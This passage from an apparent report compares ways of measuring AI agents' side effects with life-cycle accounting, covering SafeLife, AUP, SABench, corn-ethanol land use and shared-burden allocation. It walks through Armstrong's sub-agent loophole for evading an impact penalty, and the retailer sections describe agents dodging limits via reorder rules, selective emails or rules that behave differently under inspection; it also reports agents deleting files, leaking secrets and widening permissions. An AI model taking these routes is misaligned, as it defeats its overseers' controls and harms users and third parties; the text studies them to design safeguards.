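*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) then introduced a more complicated test world, based on Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells in which a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. In SafeLife, an agent moves around the grid, building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns lie nearby, and the agent's reward doesn't depend on them. The test is whether the agent leaves them alone without being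 told to.

Patterns can keep changing long after the agent leaves, so Wainwright and Eckersley ran the world for 1,000 further steps from where the agent stopped, did the same for a world in which it had never acted, and compared the average positions of the green cells. The score is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, and removing it counts as 1. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh) divides this score by the number of green cells in the untouched world. An agent that destroys four out of seven cells then scores 4/7, or 0.57. The score can exceed 1 if the agent makes green cells multiply.

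This measure is repeatable but not timely, because it needs a full simulation of the world without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley intended it only for testing. An agent trained on the score would learn to protect green cells and might be careless with everything else.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife with only a single auxiliary goal. They had an agent act at random, trained a small neural network to compress its observations into one number, and used that number as the goal. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

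| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while other cells spread at random | 39% | 11% higher |

They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. It prevented side effects well in the first three tasks, where little changed by itself, and did better than AUP in two of them. In the fourth task the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. This is the same weakness the starting-state baseline showed in the sushi bar, a much smaller world.

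The results were promising for a method that had no information about green cells. But the test used the same worlds the agents had trained in, and in a second experiment on the first task, the penalised agents caused just over half the side effects of an unpenalised agent, rather than 28%. Adding more auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but here it did not bring the improvement Turner and colleagues expected.

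Ordinary training did not reliably solve the problem either. Burden and colleagues trained two kinds of agent without a side-effect penalty and tested each version on 13,000 games. When they increased one kind's training from 5 million to 30 million steps, its success rate rose from 4% to 30%, while its side-effect score went from 0.23 to 0.25. The other kind's side-effect score improved from 0.32 to 0.24, with almost all of the improvement in the first 10 million steps. The safest agent overall succeeded only 4% of the time. Side effects were worst in games where the agent earned a moderate reward, perhaps because it knew only part of what to do.

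### Language-model agents

SafeLife agents learned one game from scratch, whereas the retailer's agent is a language model that has already learned what suppliers and invoices are. It can also do more kinds of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and demonstrated exploits involving agents and computer files. Agents overwrote files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files or passwords. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm, but they show where an accountant should look for it.

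Instructions can contribute to harmful changes even when nobody intends harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) groups the wordings that led computer-using agents to cause harm. In 17.6% of the cases, a request to keep something up to date or working permanently led agents to install background programs or change startup settings. Another 9.4% involved vague requests to make files accessible, and agents loosened permissions too far. A penalty for gains in the agent's own abilities might catch some of these changes, but a count of deleted files would miss them.

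Some researchers have adapted the older measures to language models. AUP needs the agent to learn a value for every auxiliary goal, which is slow even in a game. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but accepts any scoring function in place of those learned values. In principle, the retailer could write a program that scores how easily it can still change suppliers, and compare the score with and without a proposed action. Replacing the learned values with such a program makes the method much more practical, but whoever writes the program then has to make the value judgement.

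*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much control an agent has over what happens next, without reference to a particular goal. The measure is mainly for evaluating agents' abilities. As a measure of impact, it would have a flaw that Krakovna and colleagues had already identified, which is that an agent's total control can stay the same when it loses one option and gains another. For example, the retailer's agent could destroy one supplier's records and gain access to another's without changing its score.

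### Checking files and accounts before and after

A more direct method is to copy the files and accounts before and after the run and list the differences. If the task required changes to 22 supplier records and the list shows 25, somebody has to explain the other three. The method is quick, repeatable and needs no theory of value. But it uses the starting state as its baseline, so a price that an employee changed during the run looks like the agent's work. The retailer can solve that by running the agent on a separate copy where nothing else changes, or by recording who made each edit.

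Benchmarks for language-model agents use similar checks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the expected one, and that AppWorld also looks for unexpected modifications. A check that tests only whether the requested change happened can miss an email to the wrong person. Checks of the final state can also miss an edit that the agent reverses before the end, although someone may have acted on it in the meantime.

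*Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore checks the record of every action. Its benchmark, SABench, contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of permitted changes, and

collateral damage = changes the agent made − (changes the user authorised + routine bookkeeping),

where the minus sign means removing the permitted items from the list. If the user asks the agent to reply to a customer, for instance, a reply is fine but an extra comment on a linked internal ticket is collateral damage.

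Eleven leading models each attempted every task in the benchmark, for 2,211 runs in all. The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, and about half of those runs affected someone outside the organisation. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Completing tasks and avoiding unauthorised changes were fairly separate skills. DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

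Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. If a user asked an agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and there were two, the agent was supposed to ask which one. Agents were told to do this, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks. The paper's most quoted figure is that 12.8% of successful runs caused collateral damage. This includes the ambiguous tasks, which automatically count as successful because they have no goal to check. Without them the figure is 4.1%, a better estimate of how often an agent that does what the user asked also causes collateral damage.

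Deciding which changes to permit takes judgement. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark reviewed a sample of changes. A majority reached a clear verdict on 78 of them and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but some other changes had no majority. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%. A budget based on such a list can still be repeatable if the retailer writes the list before the run.

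In a smaller test of three models, requiring confirmation before changes cut collateral damage by 52% to 71% but also reduced the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points. The retailer might accept that reduction for orders above a certain size, but it would be hard to justify for routine corrections to product codes.

SABench lists unauthorised changes but doesn't estimate how much harm each one does, so in LCA terms it produces an inventory without conversion factors. Its authorisation check looks at which item and which fields the agent changed, so an order for 400 crates instead of 40 could pass if it went to the right supplier. The separate check on the goal would have to catch the error. The retailer therefore needs both a list of permitted changes and a count of crates.

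### Worlds that nobody can fully observe

All of these measures assume that someone can observe the state of the world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) objects that this is unrealistic for powerful agents in open environments, where states are hard even to define. For example, an office benchmark can list every email and ticket, but nobody can list every consequence of an email after it reaches a supplier.

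Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow *T*. An agent's actions are easy to record, so this limit is repeatable and timely. Osogami assumes that each action is harmless in normal circumstances, because developers can identify and remove the dangerous ones. That is doubtful for agents that can run arbitrary commands. Agents in some of the file incidents wiped entire drives, which can take only a single command. Osogami is mainly concerned with catastrophes that require long plans, and a limit on consecutive actions suits that risk better than the risk to a retailer's files.

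To address the same difficulty, Naiff and Goel instead propose that the agent estimate its impact from what it can observe and predict, and ignore effects nobody could foresee. They also discuss an older proposal to describe the world through billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of a stock exchange, and require the agent to leave those measurements close to their expected values.

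The retailer can use a much shorter list.

| What it watches | Comparison | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Crates on order | The eight-week average, or a quantity the purchasing manager approves | Every crate above it, without subtracting shortages elsewhere |
| Supplier records | A copy from before the run, with staff edits removed | Every change outside the permitted list |
| Emails | The recipients and purposes the task allows | Every other message, even if the agent later apologises |
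| Passwords and permissions | The agent's access at the start | Every gain, as well as any loss for someone else |

The retailer can check all four before an action goes through, by testing the action on a copy or comparing it with the list. The table covers only what the retailer's own systems record, so a supplier's hiring of extra workers to pack a mistaken order would not appear in it.

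## Counting effects that pass through markets, people and sub-agents

The supplier's extra workers are an indirect effect of the agent's order, meaning one that occurs through the responses of markets, people or other systems. An account that ignores indirect effects can make a harmful product look beneficial. The best-known case in life-cycle assessment is ethanol made from American corn, which fuel companies blend into petrol.

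### Corn ethanol and land cleared elsewhere

Burning ethanol releases about as much carbon dioxide as burning petrol. Assessors considered ethanol cleaner because they subtracted the carbon that corn absorbs from the air as it grows. Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, objected that most of the land was already growing something. If a farmer sells corn for fuel instead of animal feed, the field absorbs no more carbon than before. But feed becomes scarcer, its price rises, and farmers elsewhere plough up forest or grassland to grow more. When the paper counted emissions from this indirect land-use change, ethanol came out worse than petrol.

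| Grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel | Petrol | Ethanol, without land-use change | Ethanol, with land-use change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing corn or extracting oil | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Refining | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Burning | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| Carbon absorbed by the corn | – | −62 | −62 |
| Land-use change | – | – | 104 |
| Total (may differ by 1 because of rounding) | 92 | 74 | 177 |

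Without land-use change, ethanol emits 20% less than petrol. With it, ethanol emits 93% more.

The 104 grams came from a model of world agriculture. Searchinger and colleagues used it to estimate the effects of the United States making an extra 56 billion litres of ethanol a year, using corn from 12.8 million hectares. A by-product of ethanol replaces about a third of the lost feed, and higher prices lead people to eat slightly less meat. But American exports fall, and farmers abroad usually need more land to grow each tonne. The model predicted 10.8 million hectares of new cropland, including 2.8 million in Brazil.

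Each new hectare releases 351 tonnes on average, for a total of 3.8 billion tonnes. A litre of ethanol contains about 21 megajoules, so spreading those emissions over 30 years of fuel gives about 107 grams per megajoule, close to the published figure. The result depends heavily on the choice of 30 years. Over 100 years, the same emissions would add only 31 grams, though ethanol's total of 105 would still be higher than petrol's. Searchinger and colleagues calculated that ethanol would take 167 years to make up for the emissions from clearing land, or 34 years under much more favourable assumptions about yields, land and fuel production.

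### Seventeen years of revisions

Other researchers soon arrived at very different numbers. Dumortier (2009) found that the payback period ranged from 31 to 180 years, depending on assumptions about yields and which land farmers convert. Regulators disagreed too. The Renewable Fuels Association's *Differences in CARB and EPA Lifecycle Modeling for Corn Ethanol*, commissioned by the ethanol industry, reports that the California Air Resources Board (CARB) put ethanol at 98 grams and petrol at 96 in 2009. A year later, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put ethanol at 75 and petrol at 93.

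California's total included 30 grams for land-use change, according to Growth Energy's *Comments in Response to California Biofuels Land Use Change Public Forum*, another industry document. In 2015 California lowered this to 19.8 grams, which CARB's *Detailed Analysis for Indirect Land Use Change* describes as the average of 30 model runs with results from 10.6 to 34.3. Much of that range came from the assumption about how much farmers raise their yields when crop prices go up. In one set of otherwise identical runs, the result fell from 28.1 grams to 12.1 when the assumed yield increase from a 10% price rise went from 0.5% to 3.5%.

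The revised model also included a new category of land, cropland-pasture, which farmers have used for both crops and grazing. Leland, Hoekman and Liu (2018), in *Review of modifications to indirect land use change modeling*, found that cropland-pasture made up most of the converted land. This helps explain the gap between California's figures and the original estimate. Per litre of ethanol, California's runs convert 30% to 62% as much land as Searchinger and colleagues' model, and each converted hectare releases roughly a third to a half as much carbon.

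Estimates of corn ethanol's emissions are still disputed. Scully (2021) reports that published estimates of its total emissions fell from about 105 grams in 2009 to about 52 more recently. Malins and Searle (2019), in *A critique of lifecycle emissions modeling*, challenged the evidence for a favourable estimate that drew on a US Department of Agriculture report. When California held a public forum on the subject in November 2025, DTN (2025), a farming news service, reported an industry-commissioned claim that the state's value overstates emissions by 300% to 400%. Growth Energy wants the state to use 6.1 grams instead. Other critics say California's model makes diverting good farmland to fuel appear to add almost no emissions. CARB's *LCFS Land Use Change Assessment* still lists the 2015 model as the current version.

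The dispute did settle that leaving out land-use change is also a choice. CARB argued that doing so would amount to assuming it was zero, which would let fuels about as bad as petrol count as low-carbon. CARB and Searchinger et al. also agree that fuels made from waste, such as used cooking oil, largely avoid the problem because nobody has to clear land to replace the waste.

They did not settle the size of the effect, and trade statistics can't easily do so. CARB's model predicted that ethanol would reduce American corn exports, but exports stayed fairly steady while Chinese demand grew. CARB replied that the model predicts only how much lower exports are than they would have been without the extra ethanol. That is the right comparison for a consequential account, but nobody can observe what exports would have been. EPA's *Workshop on Biofuel Greenhouse Gas Modeling* describes how the agency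 ran the same scenarios through five models to find out where they differed. This can explain why models disagree, but it doesn't show which one is right.

### Leakage and rebound

An account has leakage when its total falls because an activity has moved outside the system boundary. Carbon leakage usually means that a climate policy in one country pushes emissions into another. In Searchinger and colleagues' model, 8.6 of the 10.8 million hectares of new cropland are outside the United States, so an account that stopped at the US border would miss about 80% of it.

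A rule can cause leakage even when everyone follows it. Searchinger and colleagues considered a ban on biofuels grown on newly cleared forest. Fuel companies could comply by buying corn from existing fields, and farmers would then clear forest to replace the food those fields had supplied.

A rebound effect is extra use that follows an efficiency gain and cancels some of the saving. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) cites research using Google Maps data, which found that AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4%. If easier journeys led people to drive 3.5% more, the saving would disappear, and any driving beyond that would raise emissions. Economists call such a rise Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

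Luccioni and colleagues argue that AI could follow the same path. More efficient chips make AI cheaper, so companies find new uses for it, build larger models and buy more chips. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips had become more efficient. Luccioni and colleagues also consider effects beyond direct rebound. A household robot saves time that its owner may spend on a shopping trip, and a new AI feature may persuade people to replace a working phone. They conclude that assessors should combine LCA with economic and social research, because the footprint of a single prompt can't show these effects.

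How far use rises depends on demand. Suppose the energy per prompt falls by a factor of *k*, the price falls equally, and use rises by a factor of *k<sup>ε</sup>*, where *ε* measures how strongly people respond to the price. Then

new total energy = old total energy × *k*<sup>*ε* − 1</sup>.

Google's 33-fold improvement shows how sensitive the total is to *ε*. If *ε* is 0.5, people send nearly six times as many prompts and total energy still falls by 83%. If *ε* is 1, the total stays the same, and if *ε* is 1.2, it doubles. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that developers will put any further gains into deeper reasoning and wider use, which would mean an *ε* of about 1 or more.

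The evidence so far doesn't establish that. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports Google's 33-fold improvement alongside the company's warning that AI's growing energy demand may make its emissions harder to cut. But demand would also have grown if AI had only become more useful, so we can't tell from the rise in chip sales how much of the growth was caused by efficiency. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that similar warnings during the dot-com boom proved wrong because data centres became much more efficient. Masley also points out in *Jevons’ Paradox* that more use isn't always a loss.

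For the retailer, rebound depends mostly on who decides to run the agent. If a better model cuts the cost of a reconciliation from $40 to $10, the purchasing manager may start running it every day instead of every week, which would raise the monthly bill from about $170 to $300. The retailer's $200 monthly ceiling would prevent this, but a limit on each run wouldn't.

### An email, an order and a price

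An agent can also affect the world through other people's decisions. Suppose the retailer's agent emails a soap supplier to say that demand may rise, and the supplier's sales manager sets aside 30 crates. The agent hasn't ordered anything, and another manager might have ignored the message. Before sending it, the retailer can estimate only an average effect. Unlike researchers studying how ethanol affects farmers worldwide, the retailer can measure that average with a randomized experiment, by sending the message to half of its 300 suppliers and comparing what the two groups do.

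An order can cause another company's software to place orders of its own. Suppose a supplier's program orders 200 crates from the factory whenever stock falls below a certain level. A retailer's order for 10 unneeded crates will usually trigger nothing, but about one time in 20 it will bring forward a factory order for 200. The average effect is therefore 10 crates, and the retailer can use that figure without knowing how much the supplier has in stock. The calculation fails if the program also predicts future sales, because it might treat a mistaken order for 400 crates as a lasting rise in demand and keep ordering at that rate for weeks.

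A large purchase can also raise the price that other buyers pay. If the agent buys most of a wholesaler's soap and the price of the remaining 600 crates rises by $1 a crate, other shops pay $600 more. The wholesaler receives that $600, so recording it as damage would be misleading. People's responses to the higher price often matter more, as the biofuel case shows. In Searchinger and colleagues' model, ethanol reduces world consumption of meat by 0.9% and dairy products by 0.6%, and around half of this reduction comes from poorer diets. In a carbon account, the resulting drop in emissions counts as a benefit. The retailer's crate count would similarly leave out the harm to a small shop that can no longer afford soap.

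### Armstrong's sub-agent problem

An agent may also build another agent to act for it. Under a resource budget, it gains nothing by doing this, because the sub-agent's tokens count against the original agent's budget. An impact penalty may lack this protection, for reasons the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explains in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

In his example, an agent in a gridworld earns a reward if any robot reaches a blue button. It also has a simple version of the AUP penalty, which depends on how quickly it could reach a red button. Parts for a second robot are lying nearby. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent can avoid the penalty as follows:

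1. It assembles the robot without legs. It can still reach the red button as quickly as before, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the robot to do nothing for two turns and then do as it likes.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the robot on. The robot can't help or obstruct it during those two turns, so there is still no penalty.
4. It then does nothing, forever. The penalty now compares doing nothing with doing nothing, which is always zero.

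The robot can now act unrestricted by the penalty. In accounting terms this is leakage, because the system boundary contains only what the first agent can do and the robot is outside it.

Inaction rollouts close part of this gap. The agent does nothing after building the robot, both in the simulated future and in reality, so the robot can't behave well only in the simulation. If the rollout assumes that the agent does something else, the robot can behave well when it sees the agent doing that and differently when it sees the agent doing nothing, and the penalty then measures only the good behaviour, which never happens in reality.

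Armstrong also examined three impact measures under the ordinary inaction baseline instead of the stepwise one.

| Impact measure | Can the agent build a sub-agent without a penalty? | Does the sub-agent defeat the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| AUP | Probably | Mostly |

"Twenty billion questions" is the older proposal to keep billions of measurements of the world close to their expected values. A changed measurement counts no matter who changed it, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by using a sub-agent. Relative reachability penalises lost options, and the agent can't hide a loss of its own options by building a robot. AUP also penalises gains in the agent's own abilities, but a sub-agent can gain power without making the first agent more able.

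Suppose the shortest path to the blue button passes close to the red one. The agent has to take a longer path, because it is penalized for increasing its ability to press the red button, and moving closer would do that. But it can build a robot that takes the short path. Even when the robot is beside the red button, the agent is no more able to press it, provided the robot doesn't take orders. If the agent could shout "go south!" and be obeyed, the robot's position would count as part of the agent's power. The agent therefore avoids the penalty by giving up control of the robot, which is a worrying thing for a safety measure to encourage.

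A designer might try to add the sub-agent's abilities to the penalty, but would first have to define a sub-agent. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the red button could replace the robot. The boulder can't turn because of its momentum, and the robot won't because of its programming. It's unclear what either could do if it chose differently.

In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one reader compared the problem to parents whose son breaks a vase. Their responsibility depends on many things, including the child's age, so the reader thought a reliable measure would need detailed knowledge of the environment. Turner, who had helped develop AUP, disagreed, saying that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a "red herring" in measuring impact. Someone replying to an earlier post blamed the stepwise baseline and expected AUP to be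 safe with the ordinary inaction baseline, but the robot on the short path is evidence against this.

Turner is right that 360 unwanted crates are a problem whoever ordered them. But the retailer's limit applies to one agent, so the retailer still needs a rule for deciding which crates count toward that agent's limit. The SafeLife results support Turner's claim about complexity, but the experiments didn't test this loophole because their agents couldn't build other agents.

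### Three fixes tried on the retailer

The retailer's agent could create something similar without robot parts by adding an automatic reorder rule to the stock program and then ceasing to run. The agent's own permissions would not change, and people wouldn't normally call the rule an agent.

Suppose the agent does three things in one week to avoid running out of soap. The retailer counts all later effects toward the week in which the agent acted, and sets a limit of 20 crates beyond what the task requires.

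| Action | Extra crates in reality | Counted on a one-night test | Counted on a four-week test | Counted with a surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 50 crates when the shop needs 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Emails the supplier that demand may rise | 30 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Adds a reorder rule that starts in three weeks | 60 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 70 | 35 |

Every action passes the one-night test on copied records. Widening the boundary to four weeks catches the reorder rule, and is equivalent to adding land-use change to the ethanol account. The test measures crates rather than the agent's abilities, so it works whether or not the rule counts as a sub-agent. "Twenty billion questions" still works in Armstrong's analysis for the same reason. But the retailer's copy doesn't contain the supplier's sales manager, so the test misses the email. Adding a model of the manager would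 make the count less repeatable, since two accountants could make different assumptions about people, just as California's model runs gave different results for farmers.

A default amount can cover effects that nobody can trace individually. California adds 19.8 grams to corn ethanol and 71.4 to palm biodiesel, whichever farm the crop came from. A farmer can't avoid the addition by proving that a field has long been farmed, because the damage happens elsewhere, through the market. The retailer could count 5 crates against the agent for every email that discusses future demand and 20 for every new automatic rule. The numbers in the table are too low, but they still stop the agent, and anyone can calculate them before the agent acts.

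However, an average hides rare, large effects. If one email in 50 leads a supplier to prepare 250 unwanted crates and the others do nothing, the correct average is 5 crates per email. With a surcharge of 5, the agent could still send that one email, even though its effect is over 12 times the weekly limit. Surcharges work better for a monthly total than for preventing a single serious mistake.

Banning high-risk pathways avoids the need to estimate their effects. Searchinger and colleagues favoured fuels made from waste, or from plants grown on land that stores little carbon, because these would cause little land clearing elsewhere. The retailer can similarly limit the agent to a list of permitted actions. The agent may search for supplier details, correct product codes and prices, and send orders on a fixed form. It may not create automatic rules, grant permissions or write freely to suppliers.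 In the example, this leaves only the 10 crates from the mistaken order.

The rule has to cover the whole route to an indirect effect. A ban on creating anything that acts later would cover both sub-agents and reorder rules, whereas a ban on "sub-agents" would leave room to argue about whether a reorder rule is one. Such restrictions would make the agent less useful, because an agent that can't write freely can't ask for a discount or explain an unusual order. The retailer could let it draft such messages for the purchasing manager to send.

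### An agent can change its route

Fuel companies respond to surcharges on crops. They may switch from palm oil to waste oil, which is partly what the surcharges are for. Switching takes contracts and factories, so a regulator has time to notice. An agent can try several routes in one run, and may find the one with the lowest counted impact without intending to evade anything.

This can make a surcharge wrong even if it started as an accurate average. Suppose half of the agent's emails have no effect and the other half lead to 10 extra crates each, so the retailer charges the agent for 5 crates per email. If the agent learns that the emails that lead to extra crates get faster replies, it may stop sending the others. The retailer would then charge it for 20 crates for every four emails, when those emails lead to 40. To correct the surcharge, the retailer would need to repeat its experiment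 with the new emails, preferably far more often than California revises its figures.

A fixed test period has the same weakness. The robot in Armstrong's example only has to stay still for its first two turns to keep the penalty at zero. A reorder rule set to start in five weeks would pass a four-week test. The retailer can move the clock on its copy forward by a different amount each time and search the copy for any rule with a future start date. But unlike corn, a rule can behave differently under inspection, by checking the date or whether it is running on a copy.

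The safest default is to charge any unlisted action the full 20 crates, so that using a new route requires the purchasing manager's approval. The fixed order form also shouldn't have a comments box, because an agent could use it to tell the supplier that demand may rise.

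## Dividing shared use and joint effects among agents

If the retailer adds one agent to set prices and another to plan deliveries, its agents will share software, supplier records and a warehouse, so some costs and mistakes will come from several agents at once. Life-cycle assessors have the same difficulty whenever one process makes two products. They call dividing the shared burden "allocation", and the rule they choose can change a result by a factor of two.

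### One press, two products

Pressing rapeseed yields oil, which a power station can burn, and a protein-rich cake, which farmers feed to animals. In *Differences between LCA for analysis and LCA for policy*, Wardenaar, van Ruijven and colleagues (2012) assessed electricity made from the oil. Growing and transporting the rapeseed needed for one kilowatt-hour emits about 0.85 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the later stages add about 0.01 kg. The assessor has to decide how much of the 0.85 kg to attribute to the oil and how much to the cake.

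In standard 14044, ISO (2006) gives three steps to try in order:

1. Avoid dividing the burden at all. The assessor can split the process into smaller ones that each make a single product, or expand the system to include what the other product does.
2. If that is impossible, divide the burden by a physical relationship, meaning the way inputs and emissions change when the process makes more of one product.
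3. If no physical relationship will serve, divide by another one, such as price.

One press makes both rapeseed oil and cake, so the assessor can't split the process but can expand the system. The cake replaces other animal feed, so the assessor subtracts the emissions that growing that feed would have caused. *Market information in life cycle assessment* treats chlorine similarly. Factories that make chlorine also make sodium hydroxide, so the assessor subtracts the burden of making the sodium hydroxide on its own.

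But somebody has to decide which feed the cake replaces. Wardenaar and colleagues tried two feeds and two ways of dividing the burden.

| Rule | Emissions per kilowatt-hour (kg) |
|---|---|
| Subtract the peas that the cake replaces | 0.293 |
| Divide by energy content, with 55% for the oil | 0.477 |
| Subtract the soybean meal that the cake replaces | 0.567 |
| Divide by price, with 70% for the oil | 0.604 |

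The Dutch grid emitted 0.715 kg per kilowatt-hour, so rapeseed electricity cuts emissions by 16% to about 60%, depending on the allocation rule. At the time, European Union law generally allocated emissions by energy content, while the US Environmental Protection Agency subtracted the emissions of the replaced product. The same fuel could therefore show a large saving under one law and a small one under the other. Wardenaar and colleagues argue that no allocation rule is correct, even in theory. For policy, they favour energy content because it is easy to apply and doesn't change with prices.

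An amendment to the standard, ISO's *Environmental management* (2020), acknowledges that allocation methods reflect value choices. It also restricts the second step to processes whose product quantities can vary independently. A press yields oil and cake in nearly fixed proportions, so dividing by energy content probably belongs under the third step, even though energy is a physical quantity. The British edition, *BS EN ISO 14044:2006+A2:2020* (2020), warns that readers could take the amendment to contradict the main text's order of preference, and advises them to follow the main text.

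Two of ISO's safeguards work with any allocation rule. The shares must add up to the undivided total, and if an assessor could reasonably have used another rule, they must show how the result would change.

ISO's first step is easier with software than with a press. The retailer's gateway records which agent made each call, so most token use needs no dividing. The exception is token use on work that several agents share. Suppose the reconciliation agent spends 600,000 tokens summarising suppliers' catalogues, and the pricing agent then reads the summary. If the first agent to need a summary is assigned all the tokens, each agent has an incentive to wait for the other. A fixed rule, such as half each, removes most of that incentive and keeps the count repeatable.

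### Spreading training over queries

Training is a shared burden on a much larger scale. It belongs in the developer's budget rather than the agent's, but a customer may still want to report the full footprint of a run, including a share of the training. The usual formula is

training energy per query = total training energy / number of queries over the model's life.

Suppose training used 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh), close to the 45 GWh that Bashir and colleagues assume for a leading model. Each query's share of that energy is 0.5 Wh if the model answers 100 billion queries, but 2.5 Wh if a better model replaces it after 20 billion. Google's median prompt used 0.24 Wh, so the training share would be about twice that in the first case and ten times in the second. The retailer's run of 500 calls would be assigned either 250 Wh or 1,250 Wh of training energy, and nobody would know which figure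 was right until the model was retired.

Bashir and colleagues found that several well-known language models had lasted between 13 and 25 months. They suggest that the developer start with a cautious forecast of a model's total queries, revise it every quarter or year, and make a final correction when the model retires. In the example, the developer would begin by assigning 0.5 Wh to each query. If it cut its forecast to 20 billion queries in total after the first 10 billion, it would assign 2.5 Wh to each query from then on. By the model's retirement, it would have assigned 30 GWh. It would then distribute the missing 20 GWh so that every query, including the old ones, ended up at 2.5 Wh.

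This is a sensible way to keep reports honest, because a developer can't leave training energy uncounted by being too optimistic. It would work poorly for budgets, because a run that was within its energy limit in March could exceed it in December, when the retailer can no longer do anything about it.

Requests also differ in size. A one-word classification and a 4,000-token conversation each count as one request, yet energy per request varies 6-fold to 25-fold within a single model. Bashir and colleagues recommend tokens as the unit for language models. They suggest also reporting seconds of processor time, which apply equally to images and speech. Processor time gives the fairest shares but is the hardest to forecast, because the developer has to predict both the number of future requests and how demanding they will be.

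Whether and how to count training emissions matters less for a model that answers more requests. In one calculation, training makes up 94% of a request's emissions if the model answers 10 million requests a day, but 2% if it answers 10 billion.

### Counted twice, or not at all

Thousands of organisations run Llama 3, a model that anyone can download. If each reports the full training emissions, the combined total is thousands of times too high, but if each leaves them to someone else, no report includes them. Double counting makes an account wrong when its shares should sum to a total, though it doesn't matter for a legal threshold.

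Bashir and colleagues explain why ISO's steps don't resolve how to divide a shared model's impact. Dividing by use requires a count of every organisation's queries, which nobody has for an open model, and dividing by revenue requires figures that companies keep secret. Expanding the system fails because the products built on the model don't replace one another.

ETSI nevertheless tells assessors to divide by estimated queries and by the number of models derived from the original, where those figures are available. It adds a caution that growing use will change the shares. Bashir and colleagues list three other possibilities, none of which has become a convention:

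- Only the developer reports training. This prevents double counting, but a company choosing between two models would see no difference in its own account.
- The developer publishes a fixed charge for each download or call. A charge per call is reasonable when the developer hosts the model. A charge per download isn't, because one download might answer ten queries and another a billion.
- Each user declares a fraction and explains it. Nothing makes the fractions add up to one.

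A published charge per call would be most useful to the retailer. The gateway could record it alongside the electricity without counting it toward the limit that stops the agent.

### Shares of a data centre

A data centre must own enough servers for its busiest hour, and making them causes emissions even if they stand idle for the rest of the day. Suppose three jobs each need 10 servers for an hour, two at noon and one at midnight. The data centre needs 20 servers. If it divides responsibility for them by use, each job is responsible for 6.7 servers, although the midnight job could run on servers that the noon jobs already require.

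The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, takes this into account. It treats the jobs as arriving one at a time and assigns each job the number of servers it adds to the total. That number depends on the order of arrival, so the rule averages it over every possible order. The midnight job adds 10 servers if it comes first and none otherwise. It comes first in two of the six orders, so its share is about 3.3 servers. Each noon job's share is about 8.3, and the three shares add up to 20.

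In general, let *v*(*S*) be the burden that a group *S* causes by itself. With *n* participants, the share of participant *i* is

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / *C*(*n* − 1, |*S*|),

where the sum runs over every group without *i*, |*S*| is the size of the group, and *C*(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such groups of that size.

*Fair-CO2* (Han, Kakadia and colleagues, 2025) applies this to cloud computing and lists four properties that make the shares fair. A job that adds nothing gets no share, identical jobs get equal shares, the shares add up to the total (as ISO also requires), and the calculation can be done in parts, for instance one rack of servers at a time.

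Programs that share a server can also slow each other down. When Han and colleagues ran two programs on the same machine, one took 87% longer than it would have alone and the other 39% longer. A rule based on time used would charge the first program extra for delays that the second caused. The Shapley value accounts for both the delay a program experiences and the delay it causes.

The drawback is that the number of groups doubles with each added participant. One month of Microsoft's cloud records contains about two million virtual machines, and the number of possible groups among them has more than 600,000 digits. Han and colleagues therefore treat periods of time, rather than jobs, as the participants. They divide a month's emissions among ten three-day periods, then divide each period's share among shorter ones, down to five minutes. This took 27 seconds on an ordinary processor. They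 then assign emissions to each job at the rate for the minutes in which it ran.

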